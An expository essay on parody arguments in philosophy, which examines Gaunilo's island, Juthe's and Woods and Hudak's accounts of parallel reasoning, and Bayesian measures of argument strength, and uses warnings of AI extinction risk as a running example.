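# When Parody Arguments Succeed Against Warnings of Unprecedented Risk

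## What a parody argument is and what it can refute

A parody argument applies the reasoning of another argument to a new subject, where it leads to a conclusion that nobody accepts, in order to show that the reasoning is faulty. In the eleventh century, the monk Gaunilo answered a famous proof of God's existence by using the same steps to argue that a perfect island exists. Today, parody is a common reply to warnings that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause an unprecedented catastrophe. Critics say that, by the same reasoning, humanity should be preparing for an alien invasion.

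In a 1979 book, the British childcare author Penelope Leach objected to group care for children under three. Defenders of group care answered that toddlers adapt to it. They said the other children teach them how to behave, and they become sociable sooner than they would at home. Leach replied by describing a thirteen-year-old girl whose mother has died and who now has to cook for and look after her younger brothers and sisters. The girl will adapt too. She will learn to manage and, more or less, grow up. Nobody concludes that running a household is good for thirteen-year-olds, and Leach insisted that the two arguments are the same.

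Trudy Govier (1985), in *Logical Analogies*, uses this passage to explain the technique. Leach attacks an argument that moves in a single step from the fact that very young children can adapt to group care to the claim that such care is acceptable for them. Leach keeps the step but changes the child and the hardship. The argument about toddlers is the target argument, the one the critic wants to refute, and the argument about the girl is the parody. Govier calls a parody a logical analogy, other philosophers call it a parallel argument, and persuasion researchers call it a rebuttal analogy. Govier thinks the technique works best when the second argument is clearly parallel to the first and clearly flawed. Leach's parody is clearly flawed, but whether it is parallel is more open to dispute, since a defender of nurseries could point out that the girl has lost her mother, while the toddler goes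 home to his every evening.

### Three ways to refute an argument

*Refutation by Parallel Argument* (Juthe, 2008) compares three methods of refutation from a textbook by Edward Damer. One is to write out the full argument, including its unstated premise, so that the flawed pattern is easy to see. In Damer's example, a listener calls a college orchestra's performance of Mahler terrible because the players departed from the composer's intentions. The unstated premise is that no performance that goes against the composer's intentions can be good, and few people will want to defend that premise once it is written out.

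Another method is the counterexample, a single case that falsifies a general claim. One superb performance that ignores the composer's markings would refute the premise about Mahler. A counterexample can also target the inference. The critic describes a possible situation in which every premise is true and the conclusion is false, which shows that the argument is not valid. Under the standard definitions in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*, a deductive argument is valid when the truth of its premises would guarantee the truth of its conclusion, and sound when it also has true premises. "All birds can fly; penguins are birds; so penguins can fly" is valid but unsound.

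The remaining method is the parallel argument, or parody. In Juthe's simplest example, someone says that there are probably no moral principles, because even rational people disagree about what they are. An opponent replies that people also disagree about the exact height of mountains, and that this is no reason to think mountains have no height.

Parody arguments can refute more kinds of reasoning than counterexamples can. For example, someone might reason, "Jane has red spots and a fever, so she has measles". Finding one child with spots and a fever but no measles does little to refute this, because nobody said that the signs are infallible. Juthe holds that a parallel argument can work against non-deductive reasoning like this as well as against deductions. The critic also doesn't need to state a general principle about evidence or morality that both sides would accept, which is often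 the hardest part of a dispute.

The drawback of a parody is that it shows that the reasoning fails without showing where. The opponent in the mountain example has not said what is wrong with inferring non-existence from disagreement. Perhaps disagreement is never evidence of non-existence. Or perhaps it is evidence only where no independent check is available, in which case the moral sceptic can answer the parody. Juthe expects the sceptic to reply that separate observers can verify that a mountain is there but cannot do the same for an abstract principle.

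His most striking example is the philosopher J. L. Mackie's parody of an argument that the universe has a moral government, something like a god. Henry Sidgwick stated the argument without endorsing it. It holds that what a person has most reason to do is always what best secures that person's own happiness in the long run, and is also always what morality requires. Without a moral government, self-interest and morality would sometimes conflict, so there must be one. In Mackie's parody, a general faces an advancing enemy. The general reasons that if the enemy is coming in overwhelming strength, the army must withdraw or perish. It must not perish, and it must not withdraw, because that would let down its allies. The general concludes that the enemy is not coming in overwhelming strength.

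Most readers will see that the general has gone wrong well before they can say how. Juthe traces the error to a hidden premise, that considerations about what it is rational to do can settle what the facts are. But on Juthe's account, the parody would refute Sidgwick's argument even if nobody ever found the right wording for that premise.

Juthe says that the method refutes an argumentation, not the thesis it was used to support. Mackie's parody has no bearing on whether the general will be lucky or the enemy weak, or on whether there is a god. Leach's reply likewise leaves open whether nurseries are good for toddlers. A study that followed the children for ten years might show that they are.

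A successful parody removes the support that an argument gave its conclusion, but it leaves any other grounds for the conclusion in place. The effect can be described in terms of probability. A prior is the probability that a person gives to a claim before considering a piece of evidence, and a posterior is the probability afterwards. Suppose a doctor knows that one in a hundred patients with a certain cough has pneumonia, and then sees a mark on an X-ray that is ten times as common in patients with pneumonia as in the others. The prior of 1 per cent becomes a posterior of about 9 per cent. If the doctor then learns that the machine prints that mark on every picture, the estimate returns to 1 per cent rather than falling to zero. The parody affects the argument as this discovery affects the X-ray evidence.

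### What people confuse with parody

In its strict sense, *reductio ad absurdum* derives a contradiction from a claim and concludes that the claim is false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductio ad Absurdum* gives a short example. If a nonzero number x could be divided by zero to give a definite quantity Q, then x would equal zero times Q, which is zero, contradicting the assumption that x is not zero. Nicholas Rescher, who wrote the entry, also recognises looser senses in which the outcome is merely false or ridiculous, and he counts modes of reasoning among the things that can be reduced to absurdity. Parody is one of these looser forms. It cannot refute a claim by contradiction, because its absurd conclusion concerns a different subject. For example, the fact that thirteen-year-olds should not run households does not contradict any claim made about nurseries.

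Predictive analogy compares things rather than arguments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes the usual inference that two systems alike in known respects are probably alike in a further one. For example, a drug that worked in mice may work in people, and the argument is stronger the more alike mice and people are. Leach needed to claim only that the step from "they adapt" to "it is good for them" is equally weak for toddlers and teenagers, not that toddlers resemble teenagers. Govier's *Analogies and Missing Premises* (1989) separates inductive analogies from *a priori* ones, and parodies are *a priori*. They can use invented cases, so Mackie's general need not have existed.

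A base rate is how often an outcome occurred within some set of past cases. An exchange that Govier reprints shows how it differs from a parody. The writer Norman Podhoretz had argued that marijuana leads to heroin in a substantial number of cases, on the ground that nearly all heroin addicts started with marijuana. The philosopher Heidelberger answered that nearly all of them also started with water, so water must be a dangerous drug too. His reply refutes the inference, but it contains no information about how many marijuana smokers go on to heroin, or whether they do so more often than other people. Those figures would be base rates, and unlike the parody, they could make Podhoretz's conclusion more or less probable. A speaker who remarks that earlier prophets of doom were wrong may intend either a parody or a base rate, and the two need different answers.

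That leaves plain ridicule, which is harder to separate from parody arguments because parodies are often funny at someone's expense. The communication researcher Bryan Whaley argues in *Perceptions of rebuttal analogy* that these comparisons both offer a counterargument and attack the opponent's character or competence. The balance between the two varies. In 1992, a television commentator said that for the White House budget director to criticise Bill Clinton's deficit plan after years of huge deficits was like the Boston Strangler criticising street crime. This left the director's criticism unanswered. A comparison is a parody argument only if it still contains an inference when the insult is removed.

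### How audiences respond

*Evaluations of Rebuttal Analogy Users* (Whaley, 1998) tested how people judge a speaker who uses a rebuttal analogy. Participants received one of four messages containing such an analogy, or the same message with the rebuttal in plain words. They judged the communicator who used the analogy to be less ethical and less competent. Juthe reprints one pair of messages, which argue for a controlled hunt of minke whales. One version ends by comparing a total ban on whaling to giving up pork because a single breed of pig is dying out, while the other ends by pointing out that some kinds of whale are not under threat. *Rebuttal analogy in persuasive messages* (Whaley and Wagner, 2000) used the same design and found that people also liked the analogy's user less, but it found no significant difference between the groups in attitudes towards the position argued for.

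Little and Sulik (2025), in *How do you argue with a science denial meme?*, also found that people rated parodies lower than explanations as replies to the question "If people are descended from monkeys, then why are there still monkeys?" Their 505 participants in the United States, about half of whom accepted human evolution, rated several replies on percentage scales. Some replies were parodies, such as asking why there are still Catholics if Protestants split off from them. Others explained the mistake, for instance by saying that evolution branches like a tree rather than running in a straight line. The explanations scored about 20 points higher across ratings of clarity, effectiveness and persuasiveness, among both believers and doubters. Parodies that mirrored the wording of the original did slightly worse than looser ones.

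This is one meme, and a rating measures what people think of a reply, not whether it is good. The line about the Catholics is a fair refutation whatever its score. But in both the whale messages and the monkey replies, the plain version states where the argument goes wrong, while the parody leaves the audience to work it out. Some of the dislike may come from that extra work.

Juthe recommends presenting a parody as a counterexample to a principle when opponents are likely to seize on any difference between the cases and say they can't be compared. His example comes from a Swedish newspaper, which answered the claim that people with nothing to hide should not mind internet surveillance by pointing out that most people lock the lavatory door. A defender of surveillance could dismiss the parody by replying that lavatories are not the internet. But if the example is presented as a counterexample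 to the principle that people with nothing to hide have no reason to object to monitoring, the defender has to come up with a better principle.

### The argument for acting on an unprecedented risk

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence with a long list of signatures. It calls for making the reduction of extinction risk from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader of Meta had signed when the statement appeared.

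The sentence is a conclusion without premises, and people may have signed it for different reasons. A general argument for acting on an unprecedented risk would run as follows.

1. The event is possible and may come within decades.
2. If it comes, it could be catastrophic.
3. Nothing now known rules it out.
4. Action now can lower the chance that it happens.
5. So reducing the risk deserves priority.

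Premises (1) and (3) are easy to confuse because they look alike. Premise (3) is only that nobody has ruled the event out, which is true of many things that worry nobody. Premise (1) is persuasive only if there is some positive reason to think the event could really happen, and soon.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) offers some support for premise (4). In it, the organisation's director, Dan Hendrycks, observes that the world has successfully cooperated to reduce the risks of nuclear war. He adds that the public was not thinking about pandemics before COVID-19, which is a reason not to wait for a precedent. Both remarks are predictive analogies, so the history of arms control and of disease is directly relevant to how good they are.

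The argument is not deductively valid. Someone could accept (1) to (4) and reject (5) because the action costs too much, or because the chance is so small that other dangers come first. Premises (1) to (4) do give a reason for (5), but its strength depends on numbers that the premises replace with "may" and "could". A critic who responds with an alien invasion keeps the form of the four premises, makes them about aliens instead of AI, and expects the reader to balk at (5). A critic who thinks that AI systems will not become capable enough to threaten anyone is denying (1), and needs evidence about the systems to support that, because a parody cannot.

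## What makes two arguments parallel

A critic who replaces only the subject of an argument may still change its reasoning. Philosophers have disagreed for more than nine hundred years about whether Gaunilo changed the reasoning with his perfect island.

### Anselm's argument and the Lost Island

Gaunilo was attacking a proof in Anselm's short book, the *Proslogion*. Anselm describes God as that than which nothing greater can be conceived, and tries to prove from this description that God exists. Immanuel Kant later named this type of proof the "ontological argument". In 1079, a year after the book, Gaunilo replied that Anselm's reasoning would also prove the existence of a Lost Island richer than all the lands that actually exist.

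Graham Oppy's *Introduction* to a collection on ontological arguments sets out Anselm's proof in seven steps. The table gives them, slightly shortened, next to the same steps applied to an island.

| Step | Anselm | The island |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whatever people understand exists in the understanding. | The same. |
| 2 | People understand the words "that than which no greater can be conceived". | People understand the words "that island than which no greater island can be conceived". |
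| 3 | So that being exists in the understanding. | So that island exists in the understanding. |
| 4 | If it exists only in the understanding, the same being existing in reality is greater. | If it exists only in the understanding, the same island existing in reality is greater. |
| 5 | Nothing can be greater than that than which no greater can be conceived. | No island can be greater than that island than which no greater island can be conceived. |
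| 6 | So it does not exist only in the understanding. | So it does not exist only in the understanding. |
| 7 | So it exists in reality. | So it exists in reality. |

Steps 1, 2, 4 and 5 are premises, and the others follow from them. If the argument in the middle column proves that God exists, the one in the right-hand column seems to prove that a perfect island exists.

The right-hand column modifies Gaunilo's argument. His island surpasses every land that exists, but step 5 works only for something that nobody could imagine improving. A critic can fix this by rewording the parody, as the table does. Other objections are harder to answer. A defender of Anselm might say that no island could be the greatest conceivable one, because another mile of beach would always improve it, whereas a being that knows everything has nothing left to learn. In that case, the island's description is incoherent,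 while Anselm's description of God may not be.

The critic can respond by choosing a different parody. Timothy Chambers (2000), in *On Behalf of the Devil*, discusses arguments that invert Anselm's proof to establish that the worst conceivable being exists. Chambers argues that these devil parodies raise a new difficulty, though some commentators had thought them no more troubling than the island. The complaint about beaches does not apply to them, because if complete goodness has a maximum, complete malice presumably has one too.

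Nagasawa (2010), in *The ontological argument and the devil*, claims that no parody of Anselm's argument can succeed, because each lacks either structural or dialectical parallelism with the original. Two arguments are structurally parallel if their steps match, and Gaunilo's own wording arguably fails this test. They are dialectically parallel if their premises have the same standing in the debate. Arguments whose steps match can still lack dialectical parallelism if someone who accepts the original's premises has a good reason to reject one of the parody's. The objection about beaches, if it is right, is such a reason. Nagasawa adds that a critic who corrects both faults is left with the ontological argument itself rather than a parody. For example, a critic who met each objection to the island parody by dropping something peculiar to islands would end up talking about the greatest conceivable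 thing of any kind, as Anselm was.

Peter Millican (2023), in *Nagasawa's Maximal God and the Ontological Argument*, gives a general reply to defences of this sort, though he does not go through Nagasawa's case against parodies of Anselm. He notes that defenders usually answer a parody by calling their own concept an exception. Descartes, for instance, said that his idea of God has a "true and immutable nature", unlike ideas that the intellect has put together. Millican thinks that if a critic can copy the argument as it stands, its defenders have to rewrite it. Claiming an exception looks to him like special pleading unless they show that the concept of God really has the special quality, and where that quality enters the reasoning, so that the parody no longer works.

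For the island, this means that a defender who relies on the point about beaches should add the premise that greatness has a maximum to Anselm's column and argue for it, since it isn't among the seven steps. Millican's demand seems fair, although it doesn't show that a defender could never meet it.

Millican also argues that Anselm's argument fails because the phrase "that than which no greater can be conceived" is ambiguous. It may refer to whatever is in fact the greatest. If there are no gods, that might be someone like the emperor Marcus Aurelius, and the argument proves nothing about a divine being. Or it may refer to whatever would be the greatest if it existed. That is God, but then there is no contradiction in saying that some real thing is greater than a God who is only imaginary. On another reading, the phrase refers to something that has actually reached the highest conceivable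 greatness, and an atheist will deny that any such thing exists. The description of the island is ambiguous in the same way, since it could mean the best island there is or the island that would be best if it existed. So if Millican is right, Gaunilo's parody shares the flaw that defeats the original.

Equal premises are harder to judge in a modern version of the argument by Alvin Plantinga. Plantinga defines a maximally great being as one that has complete power, knowledge and goodness in every possible world, meaning every way that things could have been. His premise is that such a being is possible. In that case it exists in at least one possible world. But by definition it then has its perfections in all of them, and the actual world is one of them, so it exists. (This relies on a system of modal logic called S5, in which what is possible or necessary does not vary from world to world.)

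Millican parodies Plantinga's argument for God by putting a rabbit in God's place. He calls a thing "omnibunnyquin" if, in every possible world, it is a rabbit whose fur naturally grows in alternating red and yellow patches. If an omnibunnyquin being is possible, then there are red and yellow rabbits. The two arguments take the same steps, so they differ in strength only if one has better premises. Most people would deny that a rabbit could exist in every possible world. Millican agrees, and says that most atheists think the same about gods. A theist can reply that gods differ from rabbits in this respect, but has to give a reason, because Plantinga's definitions do not supply one.

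Oppy gives a pair of arguments that shows the same difficulty more plainly. Both start from the premise that if God exists, God exists necessarily. In the first, the added premise is that God possibly exists, and the conclusion is that God exists. In the second, the added premise is that God possibly does not exist, and the conclusion is that God does not exist. Both are valid in S5. Theists will think the first is sound, atheists will think the second is, and neither side will have learned anything from the exchange.

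### Shared structure

Nagasawa's structural condition depends on what counts as structure. Woods and Hudak (1989) propose a general answer in *By Parity of Reasoning*. They hold that an argument by analogy is an argument about other arguments and has four steps.

1. Argument A has a deep structure that puts its premises in a certain relation to its conclusion.
2. Argument B has the same deep structure.
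3. So the premises of B stand in the same relation to its conclusion.
4. So A and B are good or bad arguments together.

The relation between premises and conclusion may be deductive validity, inductive strength or something else. A deep structure is an abstract description that covers the details of both arguments. Woods and Hudak think that people most need to compare arguments in this way when a dispute has stalled, with each side dismissing the other's premises as irrelevant or as assuming what they are meant to prove. The comparison can settle the dispute only if both sides agree that the two arguments share a structure and agree on whether the new one is good.

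Their main example is from a 1971 paper on abortion by Judith Jarvis Thomson. A woman wakes up to find that a society of music lovers has kidnapped her and connected a famous violinist's bloodstream to her kidneys. He will die if she disconnects him. Thomson expects readers to agree that the woman may disconnect him, although he has a right to life. If she may, the premise that a foetus has a right to life does not settle whether a woman pregnant through rape may have an abortion.

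Woods and Hudak describe Thomson's violinist case in abstract terms. One human being has become vitally dependent on another without the other's consent. The dependency may last indefinitely, and it severely restricts the other person's movements, invades her privacy, makes her a laughing stock and threatens her livelihood. Woods and Hudak accept for the sake of argument that she may therefore end it, but they conclude that the analogy fails because pregnancy does not share this structure. Pregnancy has a known term, and in general it does not confine a woman to bed, take away her privacy or ruin her. Someone could revise the story to fit pregnancy, but Woods and Hudak doubt that readers would then reach the same verdict about the violinist.

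This is a problem for anyone who constructs a parody, because the details that make the verdict obvious often have no match in the target. It is less clear whether Thomson's story has this problem. The connection in the story is at first supposed to last nine months, and Thomson asks about nine years or a lifetime only later, so the indefinite term belongs to a variation on the case. And many readers would say that the woman may disconnect herself even if nobody ever laughs at her, in which case the embarrassment has no part in the argument.

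Juthe's definition excludes such irrelevant details. Two arguments are parallel if every element that determines the merit of one has a counterpart in the other, and the counterparts stand in the same relations to each other. Juthe agrees that the violinist is a poor match, but for partly different reasons. Disconnecting him looks like letting someone die, whereas abortion looks like killing. Parents have duties to their children that nobody has to a stranger. Being tied to a bed is also far more restrictive than most of a pregnancy. These points are all open to dispute, but each includes a reason why the difference would matter.

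The reason is essential, because any two arguments differ in countless ways. Woods and Hudak stress that a difference counts only if it affects how good the argument is. They imagine a father who gives pocket money to one of his young sons, and a neighbour who says he should therefore give some to the other. It could be relevant that the second boy has been naughty, but not that his hair is a different colour.

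Juthe argues that parallel arguments need not have the same logical form, contrary to the common view. He cites Mackie's parody about the general. Sidgwick's argument looks valid, whereas the general's is clearly invalid, because an army that must not perish may still perish. Despite this difference in form, Juthe thinks the refutation plainly works, because both arguments rely on the same hidden premise. Woods and Hudak could probably accept this example, since the deep structure they find in the violinist case is much looser than the forms in a logic textbook.

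We still need to identify which elements of an argument support the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why neither counting similarities nor matching structures is enough. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, has the same formal properties as "is congruent with", said of line segments. For example, both relations are symmetric. Swans of the same colour are often found in groups, but nobody would infer that congruent line segments are. A closer match can even make an analogy weaker. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which gives some support for life on Mars. Ancient Mars was probably warmer than Mars is today, so it resembled those lakes less. But the analogy is better evidence for life on ancient Mars, since the microbes survive in spite of the cold and not because of it.

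The philosopher Paul Bartha, whose 2010 account the encyclopedia describes, sets two conditions instead. The reasoner must state how the features that the two cases share are connected, in the familiar case, to the further feature at issue. There must also be reason to think that the same connection could hold in the new case, with no critical difference to prevent it. For example, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, so someone might guess that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. To judge the guess, Bartha would look at the proof about rectangles, pick out the facts it uses, and ask whether any of them fails in three dimensions.

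Bartha's conditions apply to analogies in general. For a parody, the familiar case is the parody itself, and the further feature is that it is a bad argument. The critic should state what makes it bad and give some reason to think the target could have the same flaw. Juthe requires less, since he thinks a parody can refute an argument before anyone has located the flaw. He is right, but a critic who knows the flaw can tell much more easily which differences between the two arguments matter.

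Heidelberger's reply to Podhoretz is a good example. Blaming water for heroin addiction is absurd because everyone drinks water, including people who never touch heroin. Whether the argument about marijuana has the same flaw depends on how many marijuana smokers never go on to heroin. Suppose a town has 100 heroin addicts, and 95 of them smoked marijuana first. If 5,000 other residents have smoked it too, fewer than 2 per cent of marijuana smokers became addicts. If only 100 others have, almost half did, and marijuana differs from water in a way that matters to the argument.

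### Every valid argument shares a form with a bad one

In 1975 the logician Gerald Massey raised a difficulty for anyone who hopes to prove an argument bad by its form. Bowles (1999), in *The Asymmetry Thesis and the Diversity of "Invalid" Argument-Forms*, quotes his thesis that "our ability to prove validity totally eclipses our ability to show invalidity". To prove that an argument is valid, it is enough to find one valid form that it has. To prove that it is invalid, it is not enough to find an invalid form, because every valid argument has some of those as well. Consider these two lines:

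> All bears are mammals and Bruno is a bear, so Bruno is a mammal.
>
> Paris is in France, so Moscow is in Spain.

The line about Moscow comes from *Can we have a Theory of Fallacies?* (Davies 2012). It and the line about Bruno both have the form "something, therefore something". That form is invalid, because an argument can have it and still have a true premise and a false conclusion, as the Moscow line does. But there is nothing wrong with the argument about Bruno, because it also has a more detailed form that is valid. So finding a bad argument with the same form as the target doesn't by itself prove anything about the target.

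Massey allowed one exception, which he regarded as trivial. An argument with true premises and a false conclusion is invalid. This doesn't help when people are arguing about whether the conclusion is true.

Some logicians have replied that certain forms do make arguments invalid. Gary Iseminger's example is "p or not-p, so q and not-q". Every argument of this form has a true premise and a false conclusion, so it is invalid, but hardly anyone argues like that. Bowles adds more ordinary forms, such as "most xs are ys, so this x is a y". With a few odd exceptions, which Bowles admits still need clarifying, an argument of this form makes its conclusion probable but not certain, so it is invalid. Proving such an argument invalid may not count against it, though. If most of the trains on a line are late, it is reasonable to expect the next one to be late, even though the inference is invalid.

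Woods and Hudak accept that every argument has some invalid forms. They consider calling an argument invalid only if all its forms are, but see that this would misclassify "this is red, so it is coloured", which is valid without having an obviously valid form. They still require parallel arguments to share a structure, and add that this structure must determine whether each argument is good. By this test, the line about Moscow is not parallel to the argument about Bruno, because the Bruno argument depends on the word "all" and the repetition of "bear", and the Moscow line has nothing that corresponds to either.

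No mechanical test can guarantee that a comparison has captured everything that matters. Davies compares "the wall is red, so it is not green" with "the wall is red, so it is not crumbling". The wording is almost identical, but the first argument is good because nothing can be red and green all over, and the second is bad because plenty of things are red and crumbling. A defender of the first argument can answer the parody by stating the assumption behind that argument and pointing out that the parody's corresponding assumption is false.

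Davies also argues that refutation by analogy refutes itself. On his reconstruction, the critic reasons that some argument of a certain form is invalid, and therefore every argument of that form is invalid. The argument "some Englishman is a drunkard, therefore every Englishman is a drunkard" also goes from "some" to "every", and it is obviously invalid. By the critic's own method, then, the critic's reasoning must be invalid too.

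Davies is right that one invalid argument does not condemn every argument of the same form, as Bruno and Moscow show. But a critic needs only the weaker principle that one bad argument of a given form shows that the form alone does not make an argument good. The defender must then find something else in the target argument that supports the conclusion and that the parody lacks. Davies himself thinks it quite proper to challenge someone by saying "you might as well argue..." and giving a parallel case, but he denies that the challenge proves the argument invalid.

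### Three tests

The following tests combine requirements from Nagasawa, Millican, Woods and Hudak, Juthe, and Bartha, none of whom gives the three tests as a set. A parody refutes its target if it passes all three.

1. Same inference: there is no relevant difference between the two arguments, meaning no difference that changes how well the premises support the conclusion.
2. Equal premises: each premise of the parody is as well supported as its counterpart in the target, so that nobody can reject one and keep the other.
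3. Unacceptable conclusion: the conclusion of the parody is wrong, on grounds that the defender of the target shares.

If a parody passes these tests and its conclusion is wrong, the target no longer gives anyone a good reason to believe its own conclusion. The parody must have a false premise or a bad inference. If the inference is bad, so is the target's, because it is the same inference. If a premise is false, the defender has no better support for the corresponding premise in the target. This fault is traditionally called "proving too much", because the same reasoning would also establish things that are plainly false. Oppy goes further in *Maydole on Ontological Arguments*, holding that no argument open to a successful parody is sound.

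Juthe, drawing on Govier, gives a similar list. He says a parody's strength depends on how clearly it is parallel to the target, how clearly its premises are true or plausible, and how clearly its conclusion is neither. The test of equal premises differs from his second point because it compares each premise with its counterpart in the target, so a parody with a doubtful premise can still succeed if the matching premise is just as doubtful. The red and yellow rabbit example is meant to work this way.

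Three parodies that Juthe reprints show how the tests apply. One is Ted Sider's reply to an argument for the soul that Sider reconstructs from the philosopher Richard Swinburne. The argument says that, necessarily, if I continue to exist without any of my present physical matter, I have a soul. It is possible that I continue to exist in that way. So I have a soul. Sider's parody says that, necessarily, if something is a bachelor, it is unmarried. It is possible that Bill Clinton is a bachelor. So Bill Clinton is unmarried. The parody uses the same inference, both its premises are beyond reasonable doubt, and everyone knows that Clinton is married. It therefore passes all three tests and refutes the argument as Sider states it.

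James Fieser's parody of an argument for God is less successful. The target argument is that conditions suitable for life on Earth are probable if God exists and improbable otherwise, and that people should accept whichever hypothesis makes the evidence more probable. In Fieser's version, the technology for building the pyramids is probable if aliens visited Earth and improbable if they did not. But archaeologists know a good deal about how the Egyptians quarried and moved stone, so the claim that pyramids are improbable without aliens is false. The parody fails the test of equal premises because a defender of the target can reject that claim without giving up any premise about the conditions for life.

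The target may still be a bad argument, and a better parody would show it. A woman who wins a lottery was very likely to win if someone rigged the draw in her favour, and very unlikely to win otherwise. By the target's reasoning, every lottery winner should conclude that the draw was rigged. The premises of this parody are true, and the mistake is easy to find. The rule for accepting a hypothesis ignores its prior probability, which is usually tiny for a rigged draw.

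In the remaining example, the philosopher Harry Gensler argued that people who think abortion is normally permissible should, to be consistent, consent to the idea of having been aborted themselves. Since they do not, he concluded, they cannot consistently hold their view. Bryan Wilson replied that the same reasoning would rule out contraception, since people do not consent to the idea of their own conception having been prevented either. Most readers will think this refutes Gensler's argument, but someone who believes contraception is wrong has no reason to be troubled by Wilson's conclusion. Against that person, the parody fails the test of an unacceptable conclusion, even if it passes the other two.

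### The defender's three answers

The defender of an argument has three possible answers to a parody.

One reply is to deny the parallel by pointing to a relevant difference in the inference, or to a premise of the parody that is less well supported than its counterpart. Either way, the defender has to explain why the difference matters, as in the case of the red wall that is not green, because the critic already knows that the subjects are different. If the difference involves something that the original argument never mentioned, Millican's demand applies, and the defender should add that point to the argument and support it.

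Another answer to a parody is to accept its conclusion. On Woods and Hudak's account, the relation between parallel arguments is symmetrical, so showing that two arguments are either both good or both bad doesn't show that they are bad. Someone who is more confident in the target argument than in the objection to the parody can accept both. An opponent of contraception, for example, can accept Wilson's conclusion. But the defender then has to believe everything the parody establishes, along with whatever any further parody of the same reasoning would establish. Few people would believe in the Lost Island to keep the argument it parodies.

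The defender can also repair the target argument by admitting it was bad and adding what it lacked. Podhoretz could have looked for evidence that nearly all marijuana smokers go on to heroin. If he had found it, the parody would no longer apply, because nobody could find such evidence about water. Whether marijuana had caused the addiction would still be an open question.

A defender of the argument for the soul could repair it in a similar way, by adding that nothing without a soul could have had one, just as nothing that is not a number could have been one. If it is possible that I have a soul, then I do have one. The matching premise about Clinton, that nobody who is married could have been unmarried, is false, so Sider's parody does not work against the new argument. But the argument now depends mostly on the new premise, and an opponent who thinks that people have no souls can use it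 in reverse. If it is possible that I lack a soul, and nothing with a soul could have lacked one, then I do not have one.

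## Parodies of arguments that give a reason but no proof

Anselm meant to prove that God exists, so one parallel argument with true premises and a false conclusion would refute his proof. Warnings about unprecedented risks are harder to parody because their premises only make a catastrophe more probable or count in favour of taking precautions, and new information can overturn the conclusion even if the reasoning was good. Eva and Hartmann (2018), in *Bayesian Argumentation and the Value of Logical Validity*, use an everyday example from the psychologists Oaksford and Chater. Suppose it is raining and I am about to go outside, so I conclude that I will get wet. If I take an umbrella, the conclusion is false, but the rain was still a good reason to expect it. Showing that an argument of this kind can have a false conclusion therefore doesn't show that it is a bad argument.

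### No support and too little support

Suppose a neighbour says she saw a fox in the garden last night. Foxes visit on three nights in ten, and she is ten times as likely to report an animal when it was there as when it wasn't. Her report raises the probability of a fox from 30 per cent to about 81 per cent. A sceptic replies that, by the same reasoning, we would have to believe her if she said she had seen a wolf. But if wolves visit on one night in 10,000, a report of a wolf raises the probability only to about one in 1,000, so she is almost certainly mistaken.

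The two reports give equal support, since each multiplies the odds by ten. They lead to different beliefs because foxes were much more likely to begin with. The sceptic's parody uses the same inference to reach a conclusion that nobody should accept, but this doesn't discredit what she said about the fox. If she reported a fox every morning, whatever had happened in the night, her report would give no support.

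*Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks* (2021) proposes a measure that distinguishes these cases. The strength of an argument is the logarithm of the odds it would give someone who started out undecided. The neighbour's report has a strength of about 2.3, whether the animal is a fox or a wolf. A report that she makes every morning has a strength of zero, and evidence against a claim has a negative strength. Validity is a poor guide to strength in this sense. *Defending Classical Logic against Bayesian Measures of Argument Strength* (Tod, 2026) gives the example "Lia is smart, so Lia is smart", which is valid but gives nobody a reason to believe its conclusion.

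To rebut an argument that only gives a reason for its conclusion, a critic needs a parody whose premises plainly give *no support* to the parody's conclusion. It is not enough for that conclusion to be false. Heidelberger's parody about water and heroin meets this standard.

A parody can also show that an argument gives too little support for its conclusion, but only if that conclusion and the parody's were about equally probable beforehand. If nobody would believe the neighbour about a bear, and bears are as rare as wolves, nobody should believe her about a wolf either.

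### When other reasons are stronger

Arguments about what to do raise a further problem, because a better reason against an action may outweigh a good reason for it. Alhambra (2022), in *Argumentation by Analogy and Weighing of Reasons*, uses this point to criticise Woods and Hudak's view that arguments with the same deep structure are either all good or all bad. During Europe's economic crisis, the head of NATO urged governments not to cut defence spending, because Europe had to look outwards and be ready for new conflicts. In 2012 the Spanish writer Miguel Pasquau reworked the appeal so that citizens urged governments not to cut education spending, because Europe had to look to the long term and equip itself for a global economy.

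Suppose that the two arguments are parallel, that the one about defence is good, and that the premises about education are true. On Alhambra's reading of Woods and Hudak, it follows that governments should not cut education. But suppose that governments also have to control their deficits, and that this is the stronger reason. Then they should cut education after all. Someone who thinks so accepts the analogy and the premises but rejects the conclusion, which looks inconsistent on Woods and Hudak's theory, although it is an ordinary opinion. If a war were threatening, governments might even cut education but not defence, although the arguments against cutting each were equally good.

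Alhambra's solution is to interpret each argument only as a claim that its premises favour its conclusion. A person who accepts the parallel must then agree that both reasons deserve consideration, but not that either one outweighs the opposing reasons. Woods and Hudak could reply that their theory covers inductive strength as well as validity, and that a strong inductive argument may have a false conclusion. Even so, a critic who uses a parody needs to know which kind of failure it reveals.

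Alhambra illustrates the difference with a promise to go to the cinema. If you made the promise only because someone threatened you, it was never a reason to go, and the argument that you ought to go is incorrect. If you made it freely and a friend has just had an accident, the promise is still a reason to go, but going to the hospital matters more. The argument is then correct but weak. If a parody's conclusion is unacceptable because other reasons outweigh the one it gives, the parody doesn't show that the target argument is incorrect.

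For example, a mother tells her children to keep off a frozen pond because someone could fall through the ice. They answer that someone could also fall down the stairs, so by her reasoning the family should stop going upstairs. The danger of falling is a reason to avoid the stairs, and it is why people put up handrails. But the family's need to get to their beds outweighs that danger, and nobody has a similar need to cross the pond.

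Some analogies do compare the reasons on both sides. Alhambra cites the columnist Agapito López Villa's reply to a Spanish cardinal who had objected to the alleged use of cells from aborted foetuses in research on a Covid-19 vaccine. López Villa asked whether the cardinal would let surgeons transplant the organs of a young person who had just been unjustly executed. He implied that if saving a life outweighs the horror of that death, it also outweighs the objection to the vaccine. The comparison works only if the two reasons have about the same relative weight in both cases.

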